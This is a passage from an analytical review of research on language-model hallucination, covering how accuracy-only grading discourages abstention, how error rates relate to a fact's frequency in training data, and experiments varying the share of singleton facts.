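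The 2026 *Nature* version adds an experiment on how grading affects the choice between two ways of running the same model. Kalai and colleagues asked four models the SimpleQA questions. In the baseline, each model answered once. In the alternative, it answered twice, then gave its first answer if it judged that the two agreed and abstained otherwise. The table shows the results with and without this check. The error rates are calculated from the published scores.

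| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Score when the prompt implies a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. A one-point penalty for errors reverses that choice for all four models, because the check then gives the higher score. The penalty has this effect even when the grader applies it without telling the model. In that case, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling GPT-5 about the scoring also raises its score without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18.

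Kalai and colleagues report that the check helps even when the prompt states that there is no penalty for errors. But in that condition they replaced the option to abstain with an instruction to pick the better of the two answers, so the result is about a different technique.

The experiment shows that evaluating models by accuracy can discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. It involved no training, so it cannot show that binary rewards teach models to guess. Stating a penalty also did not make the models cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four baseline models scored below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining.

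### Objections and replies

A company can publish accuracy figures and still train with a reward that favours abstention over error. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes between using a benchmark directly as a training reward and using it only to choose which model to release. If a developer uses GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, as the reward, any response without the right number scores zero, so an abstention scores no higher than a mistake.

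Kalai and colleagues reply mostly by appealing to selection. They argue that even if the training reward differs from the benchmark, developers keep the methods that score well. This is plausible, but selection is a weaker and less direct pressure than training on the score itself. OpenAI still released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains on half of SimpleQA and is slightly less accurate there than o4-mini, so the pressure is not overwhelming.

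People may also prefer an answer to an abstention. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, point out that reward models learn a preference for confident answers from the people who compare responses. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of incentives for abstention, cites earlier findings that RLHF can amplify overconfident language. If human preferences are the main cause, changing the benchmarks would not remove it. The preference can also be reasonable, because a guess with a 60 percent chance of being right may be useful if the user can easily check it.

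Kalai and colleagues reply that the value of a guess depends on how much harm an error would do. Expanding an acronym wrongly does little harm, but misstating an elevator's capacity limit could be dangerous. They also cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Binary grading scores abstentions and errors the same. But their paper contains no data on what users want, and OpenAI's rules are not evidence of it.

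Because some errors do more harm than others, a fixed penalty will often be wrong. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give the example of a wrong birthday, which is usually trivial but matters when a hospital uses the date to confirm a patient's treatment. Even Anthropic's net score rewards a model for guessing when its confidence is above 50 percent. If the prompt states the penalty, nobody has to agree on one correct value.

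That solution has a weakness, which Kalai and colleagues partly concede. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, and a model could learn to abstain when a prompt announces a penalty but keep guessing when it doesn't. This would improve its benchmark scores without helping most users. For the proposal to help them, either the caution a model learns under stated penalties must carry over to ordinary questions, or developers must set a threshold on users' behalf.

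Kalai and colleagues note that better search tools would not eliminate the grading problem, because some questions have no findable answer, such as an unlisted birthday, and binary grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

Mohsin and colleagues go further and argue that no change of this kind can eliminate hallucination. For any computable list of models, they construct a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one input. They define a hallucination as any output that differs from the correct answer, which would include "I don't know". Under Kalai and colleagues' definition, abstaining is not an error, so the proof does not rule out a model that avoids hallucination by abstaining whenever it would otherwise be wrong.

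### Testable predictions

The incentive account makes four predictions.

1. Binary rewards suppress abstention and raise errors, compared with training the same model on a reward that pays more for abstaining than for a wrong answer. Binary rewards should also raise accuracy slightly, since some guesses are right.

2. Penalties for errors reverse this. A model trained with stated thresholds should abstain more as t rises. If it follows the rule, more than 75 percent of the answers it gives at t = 0.75 should be correct. A model that abstains equally often at every threshold has not learned the rule, even if it makes few errors.

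3. Post-training makes models overconfident. Suppose a model's evidence gives three possible answers chances of 40, 30 and 30 percent. If it picks among them in those proportions, it is right 34 percent of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09). If it always gives the likeliest answer, it is right 40 percent of the time. Training on correctness therefore pushes that answer's token probability towards 100 percent, although its chance of being right is still 40 percent. But a penalty for errors also favours a single answer whenever the model's confidence is above the threshold. Overconfident token probabilities would thus fit the account without showing that binary grading in particular caused them.

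4. Regrading mainstream benchmarks would lower hallucination in released models. This prediction needs every step from grading to behaviour to hold, and a laboratory experiment on one model cannot settle it. A fall in hallucination after regrading would support it only if other changes in training could not explain the fall. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have already dropped substantially since early models, while most benchmarks still used binary grading. Regrading therefore cannot be necessary for all progress, and the prediction is that it would bring a further reduction.

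## Do models err more on facts that are rare in the training data?

The pretraining account predicts that models make fewer errors on facts that appear more often in the training data. ChatGPT's low scores on biographies of obscure people fit this prediction, but a proper test requires counting how often the training text states each fact. Hundreds of gigabytes of text are too much for anyone to read, so researchers use easier measures, such as the number of documents that mention two names together, Wikipedia page views or academic citations. The strength of the link they find between frequency and accuracy depends a good deal on which measure they use.

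### Counting documents that mention both names

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched the actual training data of several open models. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method has four steps:

1. Run an entity linker over the training data. This is a program that finds names in running text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.
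2. Run the linker on each question and its accepted answers, and take the most common entity among the answers.
3. Among the entities in the question, choose the one that shares the most documents with the answer.
4. Count the documents that contain both.

Many of these documents, which Kandpal and colleagues call "relevant documents", are not relevant to the question. The researchers read one for each of 300 questions. Of those documents, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, 27 percent contained something related, and 40 percent were no help. A question with ten "relevant" documents may therefore have only about three that contain enough information to answer it.

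They then tested models of up to 176 billion parameters on questions from two trivia-style sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each prompt began with four sample questions and answers. They measured accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one, so any abstention would count as an error.

The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55 percent when around 10,000 did. The curves had the same shape for GPT-Neo models and for Natural Questions. Accuracy also correlated with the number of documents mentioning the subject and with the number mentioning the answer, but these correlations vanished among questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both. How often the two appear together therefore seems to matter more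 than how often either one appears.

The study provides little evidence about the rarest facts. Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with no relevant documents, because linker errors were the likely cause. This would also have removed any questions about facts that really were missing from the training data, which are the facts that Kalai and Vempala's bound concerns. Most TriviaQA questions also have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so most of the curve covers facts that appeared many times in the training data.

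### Training again without the documents

To test whether relevant documents improve accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and picked 100 questions from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30 percent of C4, and trained a second model on the rest.

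The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two differed little on questions that had few, because both did badly on those.

This is the best evidence that exposure in pretraining causes correct answers, since both models were asked the same questions. However, it compares many relevant documents with none, rather than, say, ten with a hundred. For facts with few relevant documents, where the pretraining account's claims are most distinctive, the first model answered too few questions correctly for the deletion to make a visible difference.

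The second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but that doesn't remove the effect of the shorter training. They could have measured that effect by deleting an equal amount of unrelated text from a third model's data. The shorter training is still unlikely to explain the whole drop, because its overall effect was small.

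### Page views and citations

Most developers keep their training data secret, so many researchers use an entity's popularity as a substitute for counting its mentions in the data. The best-known example is PopQA, a question set that Mallen and colleagues built at about the same time as Kandpal's study. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and also found that models answer more accurately about popular entities. However, page views measure how often people read about a subject, which may differ from how often the training data mentions it.

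*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) uses a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in the training data. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without access to a search tool, for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, and checked the 100 references by hand. The prompt let the model leave a field blank if it was unsure, but still asked for five papers. Niimi thinks this effectively prevented the model from answering "I don't know".

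Only 15 references were fully correct, while 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist. For the real papers, Niimi used a small language model to score how closely each reference resembled the true one, with 1 meaning identical. The score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. This correlation covers 81 references, although 83 were graded as pointing to real papers. Many references to papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations were almost word-for-word correct.

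Niimi's *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the analysis of the same 100 references, so the two papers amount to one body of evidence. The later paper puts the start of near-perfect recall at 1,248 citations, the lowest count in a cluster of high scores that Niimi identified on the plot. The boundary is not clean, since GPT-4.1 invented a subtitle for a paper with 19,612 citations and attributed one with 3,143 citations to the wrong authors. Half of the references had more than 818 citations, yet only 15 of the 100 were free of errors.

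The similarity score is also forgiving. A reference with fabricated co-authors, journal and page numbers still scored 0.80.

Another of Niimi's comparisons is partly circular, because invented papers have no citations. References above the median of 818 citations had an average grade of 1.245 out of 2, against 0.725 for those below. All 17 invented papers presumably fell into the low group with a grade of zero. Without them, the low group's average would be about 1.09, and the gap would shrink from 0.52 to 0.16.

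Among the 68 partly correct references, the correlation between citation count and accuracy was 0.60 for the title, 0.50 for the first author, 0.31 for the page numbers and only 0.04 for the year. Niimi suggests that the model picks a year that is plausible for the topic. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because it asked for "recent" papers and included a template with the year 2023. The later paper compares four of the wrong references with the correct versions. GPT-4.1 dated all four 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

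In these results, error is linked to frequency even among facts that are far from rare. A paper with 90 citations appears in about 90 reference lists, so it is unlikely to be a singleton, but GPT-4.1 often got such papers wrong. This agrees with Kalai and Vempala's view that the singleton rate does not explain invented references.

### The frequency of a name

An entity may have several names, which a count of its appearances doesn't distinguish. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether the frequency of the exact name in a question matters too. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" to the article on Pelé. In 23.7 percent of cases in a first trial with PopQA questions, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B, an open model,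 answered correctly.

They then built a set of 14,672 facts, with at least two names for the subject of each, and tested 13 models on them. Small differences in spelling caused few errors, while aliases and abbreviations caused more. For example, Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym Jack Back. In some other cases, the model answered correctly only when the question used the less official name.

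For models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues counted two things with an entity linker:

- **Entity frequency** is the number of mentions of the entity under any name.
- **Name frequency** is the number of mentions of the entity under the exact name in the question.

The two counts tend to rise together, so Nishida and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly one count correlates with accuracy after controlling for the other. All of these correlations use the logarithm of frequency.

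| Model | Official name: entity frequency | Official name: name frequency | Other names: entity frequency | Other names: name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

When a question uses the title of the Wikipedia article, only the total number of mentions has a positive link with accuracy. When it uses another name, both counts do. So some, but not all, of what a model learns under one name is available under another.

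This makes a fact's frequency harder to define. Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact is written in only one way, so a single count is enough. When a fact has several wordings, it may appear hundreds of times in the training data and the model may still get it wrong when the prompt uses a rare name.

The correlations in the table are weak. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in accuracy. The correlations also cover only about 14 percent of the question subjects, because Nishida and colleagues had to leave out names that the linker never found, including those too rare to appear in the counts.

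### The same fact in two directions

"Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul" and "Raul has a sibling named Diego" express the same fact. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, found that models accept one statement in such pairs more often than the other, even though the same documents support both and document counts like Kandpal's would be identical.

They estimated frequency by searching Dolma, the 11-terabyte training dataset of the OLMo models, for every known name of each entity and adding up the matches. They then took pairs of spouses, siblings, twin towns and neighbouring places in which one name was much more common than the other, and asked the models whether each statement was true. The table shows how often OLMo2-32B correctly said yes to questions about married couples in which one partner had more than 100,000 mentions:

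| Mentions of the less common partner | Common name first | Rare name first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 71% | 45% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 77% | 59% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75% | 66% |

When both partners had more than 100,000 mentions, the order made no significant difference, and the model answered yes about 67 percent of the time. He and colleagues suggest that common names appear more often as the subject of a sentence, so the training text mostly states such facts in one direction. If so, the relevant frequency is that of a particular phrasing of the fact.

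A different explanation is that models tend to answer yes when a question opens with a famous name. He and colleagues did not include false statements to check for this habit, so "yes" was always the right answer. When questions about twin towns put a common name before a very rare one, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes to 89 percent of them, while the much larger OLMo2-32B answered yes to 18 percent. Better knowledge of obscure twin towns is unlikely to explain Llama's higher rate, which suggests that the habit is a real concern.

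The effect also did not appear in every case. For neighbouring places, OLMo2-32B showed no significant difference in the lowest frequency range, and Llama 3.1 8B answered yes more often when the rare name came first.

### Counting phrases

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, instead of entities. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens in RedPajama, an open training dataset, and looked up how often each sequence of one to five tokens in a question appeared there. They then tested whether these counts could predict which answers from a model trained on RedPajama would be wrong.

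The wording of the question predicted errors only weakly. On questions the model had to answer from memory, the AUROC was about 0.6, where chance would give 0.5. The model's token probabilities predicted errors better.

This weak result is not strong evidence against the pretraining account, because how often a question's wording appears in the training data can differ from how often the relevant fact does. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples asks who wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, "published on Feb 21, 1848". The sequence "Published on Feb" occurs thousands of times in RedPajama, but that count doesn't indicate whether the model was trained on text containing the authors' names. In one set of questions, 44 percent of the five-token sequences never occur in RedPajama, often because the wording is unusual rather than because the subject is obscure.

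On one test, CoQA, answers that were more common in RedPajama were much more likely to be correct. But CoQA barely tests recall of facts from pretraining, because models find the answer in a passage supplied with the question. The link also weakened when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partial overlap with the expected answer instead of requiring an exact match. A plausible reason is that short answers are both more common in any text and easier to match exactly.

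In open questions, very common outputs were often wrong. In some cases, the model printed "Q:", the label from the prompt, instead of an answer. Adding the n-gram counts to token probabilities improved error detection slightly on two of the three datasets and more on the third, partly because it caught these "Q:" outputs.

### A near-zero correlation in medical coding

Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, found almost no link between frequency and hallucination. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each medical concept a long identification number. They counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the March 2025 US edition. When the researchers marked the phrases to be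 coded, 14 to 19 percent of the models' codes were hallucinations.

To estimate how common each concept is, Born and colleagues ran a commercial language-processing program over 100,000 discharge summaries. Rarer concepts tended to have higher hallucination rates, as predicted, but the correlation between frequency and hallucination rate was weak (−0.039). It is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007), but it accounts for only about 0.15 percent of the variation. How often the exact phrase occurred made no significant difference.

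This result comes from recent frontier models, whereas most of the evidence above comes from older or smaller ones. It could mean that error rates have become less dependent on how rare a fact is as models improved. But discharge summaries may instead be a poor measure of what these models saw in training, and there are good reasons to believe this.

Discharge summaries are confidential, so they probably make up little of the models' training data. Doctors also write them in ordinary clinical prose, and the program supplied the codes. To give the right code, a model must have learned which number goes with which concept. Training text would contain these pairings in copies of the catalogue, technical documentation and similar sources, which may list a common blood test and a rare syndrome equally often. The phrases with the most hallucinated codes support this reading, since many are abbreviations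 from routine blood panels, such as MCV and RDW, which doctors write constantly but rarely next to a SNOMED number.

Two choices in the analysis may also have hidden part of the effect. Born and colleagues do not mention taking the logarithm of frequency, which Nishida and colleagues did. If accuracy improves with each tenfold increase in frequency, a few extremely common concepts can make a correlation with raw counts look far too small. The definition of hallucination also excludes real codes that are wrong for the phrase. With the phrases marked, GPT-5.2 gave the right code 30 percent of the time and a nonexistent one 14 percent of the time, so the other 56 percent were real codes for the wrong concept, which the correlation does not cover.

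Another result from Born and colleagues weakly supports the pretraining account. Models hallucinated slightly more on concepts deeper in the catalogue's hierarchy, which are more specific (correlation 0.09). Born and colleagues suggest that training text covers general codes better than specific ones, but they did not count codes in any training data. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells a rival coding system, so their comparison of products calls for more caution than this correlation does.

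Even when accuracy rises steeply with frequency, the correlation is modest if each answer is scored simply as right or wrong. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 25 to 55 percent as the number of documents goes from 10 to 10,000, roughly as it did for BLOOM-176B, and questions are spread evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between the logarithm of the count and a correct answer would be only about 0.18. The correlation of −0.039 is weak even compared with this, but its contrast with Kandpal's curves is smaller than it looks. A fairer test would be to count how often codes appear beside their names in an open dataset such as Dolma, then test a model trained on it.

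### Other differences between common and rare facts

Some stand-ins for training frequency are much better than others. Kandpal et al. found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 when they compared relevant-document counts for TriviaQA questions across five text datasets, so a count from one large web dataset is a reasonable guide to the count in another, at least for trivia. He et al. found a correlation of only 0.29 between an entity's count in Dolma, a text dataset, and the number of times it appears in Wikidata, a database of facts that some researchers use to identify rare entities. A study that relies on a measure like this may find a weak effect because the measure is poor, or a strong one because of some aspect of fame other than exposure in training.

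Models might err more on rare facts because questions about them are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with the human annotators of Natural Questions, who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The annotators did best on questions with few relevant documents, and so did GPT-Neo models when given a passage containing the answer. Questions about rare facts are therefore not harder to understand. But neither the annotators nor the models had to recall the answer, so this test can't show whether some facts are harder to memorise for reasons other than frequency, for example because they include an unusual name or a long number.

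A model that has often seen Dante and Florence together may answer "Florence" to many questions about Dante without having learned where he was born. Nishida and colleagues cite a finding by Elazar and colleagues that such co-occurrence counts can affect language models' factual predictions. Kandpal's document counts cannot show whether a model knows the birthplace or only links the two names. The deletion experiment can't either, because it removes both sources of a correct answer at once.

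*Number of phrasings.* A fact that appears in 10,000 documents is usually worded in many more ways than one that appears in ten. The experiments with names and with reversed statements both suggest that wording affects what a model can recall, so some of the apparent benefit of repetition may come from varied wording. To separate the two effects, a researcher could train one model on a hundred copies of a sentence and another on a hundred paraphrases of it.

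### Explanations that fit the same gradient

There is good evidence that frequency and errors in factual recall are linked, and the deletion experiment makes it likely that exposure plays a causal role. This evidence is much weaker support for the statistical bound, which accounts for errors on facts that are missing from the training data. A fact expected to appear ten times in a corpus is absent from only about 0.005 percent of such corpora. Beyond that point, missing facts can't explain any further fall in errors. But BLOOM-176B's accuracy kept rising up to thousands of relevant documents, far more than are needed to be nearly sure that at least one states the answer.

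Comparing models of different sizes leads to the same conclusion. Every BLOOM model was trained on the same dataset, so the same facts were missing from the training data of each. Yet on TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. Limited capacity is a natural explanation, since a small model may store only the facts that appear most often in its training data.

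Accuracy on rare facts also rose with model size. For Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, it increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who can read the relevant text. The estimate extrapolates over almost seven orders of magnitude and assumes that only size changes.

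Slow learning would produce a similar gradient. If a model needs dozens of exposures to store a fact reliably, its error rate will decline as facts become more frequent, across a wide range of frequencies, even when the corpus contains every fact. A model may also store a rare fact but fail to recall it, perhaps because a more common fact interferes. Niimi's invented subtitle may be an example, since it resembles the titles of survey papers on the same subject.

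The incentive account also fits the gradient. A model that has learned to guess whenever it is unsure will make most of its errors on the facts it knows least well, and these tend to be rare. Frequency could determine which facts the model doesn't know, and grading could determine whether it answers anyway. None of the studies above varied the reward for abstaining, so they cannot separate the two effects.

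The bound's narrower prediction about the singleton rate does not follow in the same form from these other explanations. Testing it requires an experiment that controls that rate directly.

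## Does the share of facts seen only once set the hallucination rate?

Rare facts in a real corpus differ from common ones in more than frequency, and nobody can change the singleton rate while keeping everything else the same. Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns built artificial datasets in which they could choose the rate. Their *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in February 2026, tests whether models hallucinate more when more of their training facts are singletons. Kalai and Vempala's bound suggests that they should, unless greater miscalibration offsets the higher singleton rate.

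### Film facts and bigram models

The first experiments use facts about films and a very simple kind of language model:

1. Take true facts from the film database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year.
2. Copy each fact a random number of times. The number comes from a Pareto distribution, which gives most facts few copies and some facts a great many. The chance that a fact gets more than x copies is x^(−γ), so with γ = 1 about one fact in ten gets more than ten copies, and with γ = 3 only one in a thousand does.
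3. Draw 10,000 statements at random from the enlarged collection, with replacement. A low γ produces a training set full of repeats, and a high γ produces one made up mostly of singletons.
4. Train a bigram model, which predicts each item only from the item before it.
5. Generate 10,000 statements and count those that are not in the full set of true facts.

The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent as the singleton rate went from 0 to 100 percent. Miao and Kearns also tried Gaussian and Poisson distributions for the number of copies, but these did not produce a wide enough range of singleton rates.

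A bigram model makes errors by splicing facts together. If two films have the same director, the model can start with the cast and title of one and finish with the genre and year of the other. A training set with more distinct facts offers more opportunities for this. Because the sample always contains 10,000 statements, the number of distinct facts rises with the singleton rate. A rate of 100 percent gives 10,000 distinct facts, while a rate of 20 percent gives at most 6,000, made up of 2,000 singletons and no more than 4,000 facts that appear at least twice. The experiment therefore shows that the frequency distribution of the training data affects hallucination, but it can't separate the effect of singletons from that of having more distinct facts.

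### Why the slope can be one half

For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound puts the hallucination rate at or above the singleton rate, apart from small corrections. The bigram models hallucinated at only about half the singleton rate, so the result is compatible with the bound only if they were badly miscalibrated.

With 10,000 training statements, the formula's sampling term is 7/√10,000, or 7 percentage points. The term for the ratio of true to false statements is negligible because most combinations of six items are false. If the singleton rate is 100 percent and the hallucination rate is 50 percent, miscalibration must therefore be at least 100 − 50 − 7 = 43 points.

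Such a large value is plausible because a calibrated model would be wrong nearly all the time at a singleton rate of 100 percent, but the bigram models were right about half the time. They were probably right that often because much of their output repeated training facts, which counts as miscalibration.

Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, as the bound requires, but they treat the inequality as a guide and do not check it strictly. They also report that the coefficients varied considerably with model type, capacity and data, so one half is not a general constant. Models that predicted from more than one previous item memorised better and hallucinated less. In the extreme case, a model that predicts each item from all the previous ones can only reproduce whole training statements, so it never hallucinates, whatever the singleton rate.

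Calculating miscalibration requires the true distribution of statements, which is unknown for real text. Miao and Kearns propose replacing miscalibration with a quantity based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the model's output and its training sample. Their version of the bound with this replacement seems to fail for a model that only repeats its training documents. Such a model matches the training sample exactly, so the divergence is zero, and with enough data the new bound would require a hallucination rate close to the singleton rate or above it, even though the actual rate is zero. The problem is that the proof applies an inequality for groups of statements fixed in advance to groups that depend on a model trained on the sample. Comparing the model with text it was not trained on would reveal the memorisation. The flaw does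 not affect the miscalibration values in the experiments, because Miao and Kearns calculated those from the original definition.

### Repeating examples on purpose

To test larger models, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 fictional biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They sampled these with different values of γ to obtain training sets with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. They then fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two sizes of GPT-2, language models from 2019 and 2020.

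The experiments measured the hallucination rate, which is the share of false statements when the model writes freely, and inaccuracy, which is the error rate when the model is prompted to complete a particular fact, such as a named person's birthday. Training sets with fewer singletons (facts that appear only once) led to less hallucination, faster learning and more accurate recall.

Next, they kept the training set the same and tried to reduce hallucination by making the model miscalibrated. They trained T5-Small normally for the first two thirds of the run, on a set with a singleton rate of 27.65 percent. They then repeated a random 5 percent of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while hallucination fell by about 40 percent.

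Miao and Kearns say that the repetition did not reduce accuracy, but this is compared with accuracy when the repetition began. Prompted recall then stayed roughly level, while in the ordinary run it kept improving slowly. A developer who used repetition would therefore get fewer false statements in free text but slightly worse answers to direct questions.

Miao and Kearns attribute the fall in hallucination to the model becoming very confident about the repeated facts, so that it samples less often from the uncertain ones, where it can't tell truth from falsehood. Ten copies each of 500 biographies make up 5,000 of the 14,500 examples, or 34 percent. If the model wrote about the repeated people 34 percent of the time and always got them right, while erring as often as before on everyone else, hallucination would fall by about a third. Most of the improvement could therefore come from writing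 about a narrower set of people. Miao and Kearns acknowledge this risk and compare it with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that Anthropic altered to keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

The same treatment had the opposite effect on GPT-2:

| Models | Repetition at the start of training | Repetition at the end | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little or no change | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
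| GPT-2 Medium and Large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little or no change |

The bound allows both outcomes, because miscalibration lowers only the minimum hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns suggest the difference comes from the architectures, since T5 processes its input in both directions and GPT-2 only from left to right. They did not test this explanation, and the idea that the model writes more about the repeated people does not explain the GPT-2 result either.

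Their statistical evidence is also narrower than their summary suggests. They report that the method significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight configurations, but the significance test described in the main text compares how miscalibration is spread across confidence levels before and after the repetition. That test shows a change in the model's confidence, not a reduction in false statements.

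There are further reasons not to apply these numbers to commercial systems. The models are small by current standards, and the experiments on them changed only the fine-tuning data, whereas the theory concerns pretraining. The biographies follow a few templates, while real text states facts in many more ways. Repetition could also harm skills that depend on general rules, such as arithmetic, and Miao and Kearns did not test such skills. The journal version lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", evidently Kalai and Vempala. They are well qualified to check the use of their theorem but are not independent judges of evidence for it, so a replication by another group would be especially useful.

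### When unseen statements can be true

A model trained only on true statements can hallucinate only by producing a statement that was not in its training data. *Innovation*, by Das and Srivastava, calls the probability of such output the innovation rate. The hallucination rate is the innovation rate multiplied by the share of new statements that are false. For arbitrary facts, that share is close to one. Das and Srivastava use this assumption to show that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, even if the model is not calibrated.

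Some unseen scientific statements are much more plausible than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model could almost never state something both new and true. They therefore divide unseen statements into two groups. Most remain arbitrary, but a smaller group, which they call the frontier, contains statements that the training data make plausible without settling whether they are true.

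If each frontier candidate has a 20 percent chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make, on average, one correct discovery for every four false statements. A calibrated model assigns more probability to unseen statements when the singleton rate is higher, so a higher rate should increase discoveries as well as hallucinations, provided that enough of this probability goes to frontier candidates.

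To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose materials. Each prompt gave the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal's geometry that didn't identify the atoms. The model had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy.

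They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 percent while keeping the number of examples the same. A singleton here is a set of elements that appears once in the training set, such as iron and oxygen, so the rate measures how thinly the data cover combinations of elements. Training had two stages, the second of which used written reasoning from Claude Opus 5. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in at least one of 16 attempts, with standard errors:

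| Input | Singleton rate 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With crystal geometry | 21.3% ± 0.7 | 22.5% ± 0.7 | 27.8% ± 0.8 |
| Without crystal geometry | 13.9% ± 1.3 | 15.3% ± 1.5 | 20.6% ± 1.2 |

Discoveries increased with the singleton rate for both models. They also increased in a second task, where the models had to find a single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce given levels of activity in three cell types. In the materials results above, most of the gain came in the upper half of the range, and the difference between singleton rates of 0 and 50 percent is only about as large as its standard error. The model also made many discoveries with no singletons, so the singleton rate accounts for only part of its ability to find new materials.

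The experiment also provides evidence about hallucination in a much larger model than those of Miao and Kearns. Uzunoglu and colleagues examined gpt-oss-20b's false answers on three sets of prompts:

- On unused examples from the November 2024 database, false answers and correct discoveries both increased with the singleton rate. This is what the theory predicts.
- On examples that the model had seen in training, false answers increased too. These formulas were not missing from the data, so the model must have failed to learn or recall some of them.
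- On materials from the later database, 98 to 99 percent of the model's output was new at every singleton rate. More singletons led to more correct answers and therefore fewer false ones.

The last result goes against a simple rule that more singletons mean more hallucination, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data. The later materials contain a different mix of elements, and 72.3 percent of these materials have combinations of elements that were absent from the training data.

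Uzunoglu and colleagues also controlled for the variety of the training data, which the film experiments did not. They built training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and varied the singleton rate from 0 to 40 percent. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, so greater variety can't be the whole explanation. But this design also changes how often the other combinations repeat. At 0 percent, every combination appears twice, while at 40 percent, 4,000 appear once and the other 1,000 appear six times each. The gain could come from the singletons or from the extra repetition of the 1,000 common combinations. Miao and Kearns's result on hallucination would be much stronger with a similar control.

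When Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the second training stage for three or five passes instead of one, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the singleton rate, and discoveries no longer increased with it. Extra passes helped when there were few singletons, but a single pass worked best when there were many. These results fit the theory, in which calibration error lowers the guaranteed minimum of discoveries. However, repeated training also makes a model memorise more, so the experiment does not isolate calibration as the cause. The researchers also calculated ECE from how often formulas recurred among the 16 attempts, which is not the theorem's measure of miscalibration.

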